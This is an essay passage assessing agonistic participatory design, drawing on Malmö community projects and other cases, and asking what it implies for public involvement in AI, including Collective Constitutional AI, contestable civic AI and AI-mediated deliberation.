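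Alternating between alliance and dispute avoids part of Björgvinsson's objection, since a group doesn't have to challenge a partner and win it over in the same meeting. But somebody has to decide when to switch, and after a year of alliance both the designers and their allies will have reasons to put off the next dispute. The earlier alliances seem to have been better at getting people into projects than at changing decisions. Sympathetic civil servants defended the incubator's social purpose inside the closed network and lost, but two larger projects in the city later included the women's association without the researchers having to ask.

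### Who is ready to argue?

Researchers still describe the task of participatory design much as the Malmö group did. In their introduction to papers on conflict at that year's Participatory Design Conference, Maffei, Rugeles Joya and colleagues (2026) present it as a practice for turning antagonism into agonism. This assumes that the people concerned are able and willing to argue in front of others.

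Helena Kraff, a Swedish design researcher, came to doubt this while working on small-scale ecotourism with a group of local guides and other residents of a fishing village on Lake Victoria in Kenya. In *A Critical Exploration of Agonistic Participatory Design*, Kraff (2019) found that agonism could help participants question how power worked inside the project and renegotiate its terms. But some people were uncomfortable sharing their views in an open forum, and some were better equipped for a dispute than others. She also found many hegemonies within the project, so it is too simple to set one dominant group against one marginal group. The Herrgård women also faced several hegemonies, from the business world and from their own families.

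In *Exploring pitfalls of participation and ways towards just practices*, Kraff (2018) warns that designers who speak of "the community" tend to overlook how diverse its members are, and that talk of "empowerment" or "ownership" can exaggerate what participants gain. She also doubts that designers can simply carry agonism from one culture to another. The same doubt applies within Malmö, where a public workshop suited some groups better than others.

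Paola Pierri, who spent four years working with a mental health organisation in Britain, argues in *Participatory Design Practices in Mental Health in the UK* (2018) that agonistic design takes for granted that people want to act. After long inequality, people may come to believe that they do not know what is good for them. If a designer brings them into a workshop and treats everyone there as equally able to speak, the workshop can marginalise the people it is meant to help.

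Her alternative was to train them as researchers. In a project on helping people return to work, five trainees, some of them staff and some with experience of mental health problems, chose the questions, found people to interview and analysed the answers. They then held workshops open only to these two groups. The participants compared their stories and began to see losing a job as a shared experience of discrimination rather than a personal failure. But Pierri reports that political action was far from certain, and that building the confidence for it could take years.

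Pierri's workshops resemble Björgvinsson's separate room, but she excludes others for a different reason. He wants to protect a group's decisions from stronger partners, while she is working with people who do not yet think of themselves as a group. The Herrgård women already thought of themselves as a group and had organised long before the designers arrived, but they lacked anyone with power who would deal with them as a group.

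In one California case, activists held separate meetings while also taking part in a permanent official forum. The state's Air Resources Board has an advisory committee of environmental justice activists, who campaign for the communities that suffer most from pollution. In 2022 the board asked the committee to suggest inputs for the computer models behind its climate plan, then rejected the suggestions as economically unviable. Objections raised at the joint meetings tended to get lost when the discussion moved to the next agenda item. At a separate meeting of the committee and its allies, a lawyer advised the committee to stay out of economics. A designer used diagrams to show that the board judged viability from employment data for existing industries, which left out the community work that the activists thought the plan would need. The lawyer was persuaded, and days later the committee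 used the diagrams in its formal presentation to the board.

The designer helped the activists work out exactly where they disagreed with the board, and they could then take the disagreement back to a body that had to hear them. The California committee became permanent, whereas the Malmö workshops ended after producing a report. But the board still made the decisions, so stating their objections more precisely did not guarantee the activists a different climate plan.

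### Evidence from the designers themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing projects they ran. They chose whom to work with and which experiments to write about, and readers mostly learn the participants' views through their accounts. For example, Björgvinsson and colleagues write that the women gained self-esteem, but they give no measure of it and do not report how the women described it.

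The Malmö accounts also became less favourable over time, so anyone who read only the 2012 article would have too high an opinion of the results. In 2012 the companies that had tried the women's food were reported to be more than satisfied, but two years later the researchers reported that the architects had turned the offer down. The incubator was first described as a partial success, but Emilson, Hillgren and Seravalli later said it could be seen as "a severe failure". The researchers deserve credit for publishing the bad news. They had no obvious reason to invent it, so it is the most believable part of the record.

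Outside evaluators disagreed about the work. Those hired by the agency that funded it complained for most of the project that the labs were too far from normal business support, but their final report praised the labs' broad view of innovation. A second team of researchers, working for the same agency, concluded that the labs had achieved something many people thought impossible. Neither assessment shows whether the groups involved ended up better off than they would have been without the labs.

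Cases like these can show that something is possible, such as teenagers and a bus company sharing a device for different reasons. They can also expose a weak point, as the incubator did when the decision moved elsewhere. A single failure is enough to refute the idea that an inclusive workshop will get its results into policy by itself. But these cases cannot show that agonistic design works better than a grant, a lawyer or an ordinary community organiser, because nobody tried those with similar groups and compared the results. Such a comparison would need to follow the groups for several years after the designers had left, and include people who dropped out or never came. It would be difficult, but Malmö had plenty of projects to study, with 345 in Rosengård alone.

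## What the approach asks of public involvement in AI development

The Malmö papers do not discuss AI. Later writers have applied agonism to it, but they tend to draw on Mouffe directly and use the Malmö work for other purposes. For example, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) relies on Mouffe to argue that people should be able to dispute the AI their governments use, and cites the 2010 Malmö paper for its collaboration between designers and users. Any implications of the Malmö cases for AI developers therefore have to be inferred.

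The cases suggest four questions about any attempt to involve the public in building a system. The first is who convenes it. In Malmö the researchers did, and the plan changed when a network around the Trade and Industry Agency took over the incubator. The second is whether the purpose is still open. RGRA's members helped decide what to build, whereas the women's association joined a business project whose founders had already chosen the format. The third is whether the participants can refuse. The union in Örebro could demand a halt to the planning system, while the women struggled even to slow their project down. The fourth is whether dissent changes decisions; at the incubator workshops, it changed them only on paper.

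A process can fail on some of the four questions and still be worthwhile. A company that wants to know whether blind people can use its app can reasonably set the purpose in advance. The questions matter more when the organisers present the result as the public's decision.

### A constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. To their knowledge, it produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a constitution, a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model produces pairs of answers, an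 AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices guide the training.

The 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had already read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had attracted spam. The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They did not talk to one another. They contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275. The moderators treated a demand that the AI report illegal activity as irrelevant, since a constitution could not give the model that ability.

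The researchers then used the votes to sort the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If both groups supported it equally, that meant just over 85 percent support in each. A statement that everyone in one group and 70 percent of the other supported would have failed. The researchers arrived at this threshold by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched the number mainly to reduce the risk of the training going wrong.

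The constitution therefore left out divisive statements. One said that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another said that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups. The researchers had written both as examples to start the voting, so the result shows how the procedure handled a dispute, but not that the participants raised it.

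*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. Majority rule is not quite the problem, because a bare majority could not get a principle adopted under this formula, and either group could keep one out. The problem is that a minority could only block principles. It could not add one of its own or make the developer answer its objection.

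If the constitution leaves out a principle, users may still ask the chatbot questions the principle would have addressed, such as whether a city should force a landowner to sell so that it can build a hospital. The answer then depends on the rest of the training, which the developer controls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Mouffe's complaint that every consensus excludes someone applies especially strongly here, because nobody had to take responsibility for choosing between liberty and the common good.

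The researchers saw the generally low disagreement as a good sign for the legitimacy of such processes. Some of the agreement probably reflects how general the statements were. Almost everyone wants a respectful chatbot, but people may disagree about whether it should tell a joke about the Pope. Huang and colleagues make a similar point themselves and suggest asking people to judge particular cases.

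To test the effect of the public's rules, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics. The one with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It also reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. The public had asked for impartiality, and the researchers think the model reflected these opinions less well because it more often declined to give a political opinion.

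On the four questions, the experiment does poorly as agonistic design. Anthropic and its partner convened it, wrote the opening statements, moderated the rest and set the threshold. The purpose was fixed, since participants could vote against any rule but not against the chatbot. They could decline to take part but could not refuse the product on anyone's behalf. Dissent kept principles out of an experimental model, and nobody had promised to use the results in a commercial one. The invitation nevertheless told people they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The published paper, however, says the experiment did not cover public input into a company's governance and might distract from the need for it.

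In other respects, the experiment was better than the Malmö projects. The Malmö researchers picked six groups for the incubator workshops, and confident speakers had an advantage. In the experiment, a shy person's vote counted as much as anyone's. The team also published the votes and the code, so a critic can recalculate the constitution with a different threshold.

Some of the public's input did reach a product. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company drew on this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights, which both groups had agreed on. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows individual principles in it. Until someone can measure this, even participants who won a vote cannot tell whether the model follows the principle they voted for.

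A more agonistic version would not have been much harder to run. Anthropic could have published the most divisive statements next to the constitution, explained what the model does when they conflict, and set a date when the losing side could reopen the matter.

### Contesting a city's decisions

Other researchers have tried to build disagreement into AI from the start. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) deals with contestability, the property of an AI system that lets people dispute its decisions or design and get a response. The researchers wanted designers to picture government AI as an "Agonistic Arena", a place where conflict is useful, and commissioned an infographic to show how it might work. In the infographic, a resident who disagrees with a decision argues it out with the responsible official, who must respond. Software also searches past appeals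 for patterns, and a report goes to the people who make the policy and build the system.

In five workshops, 18 professional designers from Dutch agencies used the infographic to redesign a system that Amsterdam had planned to use against illegal holiday rentals. The system would have estimated how likely a neighbour's report was to point to housing fraud, to help officials decide which homes to investigate. The designers had 33 to 55 minutes to sketch and came up with ten concepts.

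Alfrink and colleagues found nine mechanisms in the concepts and judged that four fitted the Arena. Officials and residents could correct the data or the prediction. Residents could contest a fine. Penalties could be lower for someone who had made an honest mistake than for someone running a business. The system could also allow for the chance that a report came from a neighbour with a grudge. Three of the other mechanisms treated the AI as a "Black Box", which assumes that the problem is secrecy and that explanation would solve it. The last two treated it as a "Sovereign", an all-knowing overseer that coordinates everyone for their own good. Two concepts would have sent every resident an annual assessment with a risk score.

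The researchers conclude that the Arena is a fruitful metaphor, but the evidence is limited. Two of the four mechanisms were already on the infographic, no comparison group worked without it, and the researchers, who describe themselves as advocates of contestability, did the sorting. The failures may be more informative. Right after an introduction to agonism, designers still often proposed telling people more about a decision without giving them more power over it, and a few invented new forms of surveillance.

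The study also provides little evidence about what happens when people contest a decision. Its participants were designers, not residents whom the system might have flagged. Amsterdam never fully piloted the system, because of the pandemic and new permit rules that made other enforcement methods easier.

Murray-Rust and colleagues take up the Arena and add the useful condition that information about an AI system matters to the people it affects if they can act on it. A law may force the organisation to change, bad publicity may hurt it, or people may be able to correct their data or switch to another service. Murray-Rust and colleagues expect contestability to help most where power is unequal, since it does not require the parties to agree. This is plausible, but an appeals process mainly helps people who know they have a complaint and feel able to make it. Pierri's participants in Britain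 needed a good deal of preparation before they reached that point.

### Disagreement on a screen

In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) built disagreement into an image generator. They were responding to criticism of Google's Gemini model, which in early 2024 added racial diversity to pictures where this made no historical sense, including pictures of Nazi soldiers. They thought Google had imposed one answer to a political question without showing users that there was a question.

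The interface searches Wikipedia for pages related to the user's request. It ranks the relevant pages by how controversial they seem, measured by the number of edits per editor, and keeps the top 20. A language model lists what an average person would probably picture, then uses the pages to write interpretations that challenge that picture, each with a reason and a source. Someone who asks for a picture of Jesus has to look through several competing ideas of his appearance and choose one before getting any images.

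In a laboratory study, 29 people used this interface and three others to make collages of a human subject. One of the others produced what the user asked for, another silently added diversity, and a third suggested more attractive wordings. With the agonistic interface, participants described an image they had added as expanding their original intention 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent with the suggested wordings, 7 percent with the added diversity and 3 percent with the plain generator. They gave diversity as a reason for choosing an image 48 percent of the time with the agonistic interface, compared with 28 percent with the one that added diversity itself.

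These results suggest that people think harder about a disagreement when they can see what it is about and still have a choice. The interface is adversarial in DiSalvo's sense, but each person uses it alone, so people on the other side of the argument don't find out what the user chose, and nobody can object. The selection of disputes also depends on Wikipedia's editors, so a group that never got its view onto a relevant page is unlikely to be represented.

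For *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), Gobbo, Marres and colleagues brought together 35 invited experts from universities, government, industry, campaign groups and the arts in London in March 2023 to evaluate five public controversies about AI. One concerned COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending and that journalists had accused of racial bias. Another concerned the sharing of British hospital data with Google DeepMind.

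Each group of five to seven people discussed one controversy. They cut strips of cardboard to show how important it was, who took part in it, how local it was, how many actors held power and how hard it would be to solve. They wrote their reasons on the strips and stacked them on a nail. They then had to agree on one thicker strip for each topic. Finally, they used plasticine to model the controversy as they would like it to be. All five groups thought a few actors held power.

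The agreement stage is hard to reconcile with agonism, and Gobbo and colleagues do not present the method as an application of Mouffe. They say it is about collective interpretation, not consensus. Some participants dissented. People in the COMPAS group had a strip chopped into small pieces to show how the process excluded people, and compared their finished shape to a statue they might pull down. Another group bent its cardboard into a horseshoe because it refused to choose between local and global. The organisers treated these departures from the instructions as findings.

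In London, people with opposed interests could at least answer each other, but they were experts, and no decision about COMPAS or hospital data depended on what they made. A conflict can shift power only if one side can make the other lose something, such as money, time, reputation or a vote. The Örebro union could do this by delaying a computer system. Choosing between pictures of Jesus puts no one under pressure, and neither does making something out of cardboard, unless someone takes it to a body that has to respond.

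By 2026 researchers were also studying AI agents that stage conflicts for designers. These agents may give designers good practice, but they are not affected by the resulting design. By contrast, Aakash Gautam's *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that participatory designers should question whether AI is inevitable and explore alternatives that don't use it.

### The case for common ground

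Many people would say that there is already enough conflict about AI and too little agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues gave this view some experimental support in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They trained a language model to mediate between people who disagreed about political questions, and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose hopes for deliberation Mouffe rejects. Members of small groups wrote their opinions. The model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised the leading one, and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together. The successful statements also included dissenting opinions. Today's models are far more capable and could probably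 do this better.

A mediated written exchange addresses Kraff's worry that open dispute suits some people better than others, because nobody has to out-argue a neighbour and the mediator reads every contribution.

No team of designers could meet everyone a popular chatbot affects, but a language model can summarise a million comments. Murray-Rust and colleagues list this capacity among the attractions of AI for civic participation, but also report that it can conflict with what local communities need. Scale also makes the summary harder to check. Three people merged the duplicate statements for the chatbot's constitution by hand and could argue about the wording. With a million comments, whoever runs the software has a lot of influence over which disagreements look minor, and few participants could detect this influence.

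Another argument for deliberation concerns losers' consent, political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a result. Any model a developer releases will behave in some way by default, so the debate has to stop at some point, at least for a while. People who had a fair hearing are more likely to accept a default they dislike. If designers keep telling them that every settlement is just someone's hegemony, they may conclude that no result binds them. White has a similar worry about Mouffe.

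The argument is good, and an agonist can accept most of it, since the losers in the town-square dispute also put up with the council's vote while they keep campaigning. But losers in a democracy consent partly because there will be another election. The participants in Anthropic's experiment had no second vote scheduled and no way to call one, so asking them to accept the result would have meant asking them to consent as losers without a chance to win next time.

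The same process can therefore include both tools for finding common ground and places for dispute. A mediator like Tessler's could help settle a model's default behaviour, provided the organisers also publish the remaining objections and say when people can raise them again. The tools are less suitable when the dispute is about whether to build the system at all. A group statement that welcomes a welfare algorithm "with appropriate safeguards" may be acceptable to nearly everyone and still leave out the view of the people who wanted a human caseworker.

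### No single place and one owner

The Malmö method depended on places. The researchers could find the people who rode a particular bus or lived in Hermodsdal, and they could come back a year later. A general-purpose model isn't tied to a place. The same model may help a nurse in Manila and a landlord in Malmö, and a rule that protects one of them may hinder the other. Dewey's idea that publics form around issues still helps, but a model raises thousands of issues at once, and many of the people it affects never use it. A sample of American adults is a poor substitute for all of them, as Huang and colleagues recognise when they decline to claim that their participants represent the will of even the American public.

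The Malmö approach is easier to apply to specific uses of AI. It fits Amsterdam's rental system fairly well, because that case had a city, a council, a set of rules and residents who could have come to a meeting. But a city that buys a general model and adapts it can negotiate only about its own part. If residents object to how the underlying model behaves, city officials may have no power to change it.

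The developer does have that power, and usually controls the agenda as well. It decides which questions to put to the public, which answers are technically feasible and whether to train another model on the results. The Malmö groups could sometimes get around an unhelpful partner, as RGRA and Tangram did. People who dislike the rules of a commercial chatbot can write their own constitution, and Anthropic's published code would help them choose the principles. But they cannot apply that constitution to the company's model without the company's permission. They could train an openly available model instead, if they have the money and skill, but everyone else would keep using the original.

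Björgvinsson's advice that weaker groups first meet on their own is still useful under these conditions. Disabled users, translators or teachers could work out what they want from a model before its developer invites them to vote on a list. That would give them more say over which questions are asked, but the developer could still ignore their answers.
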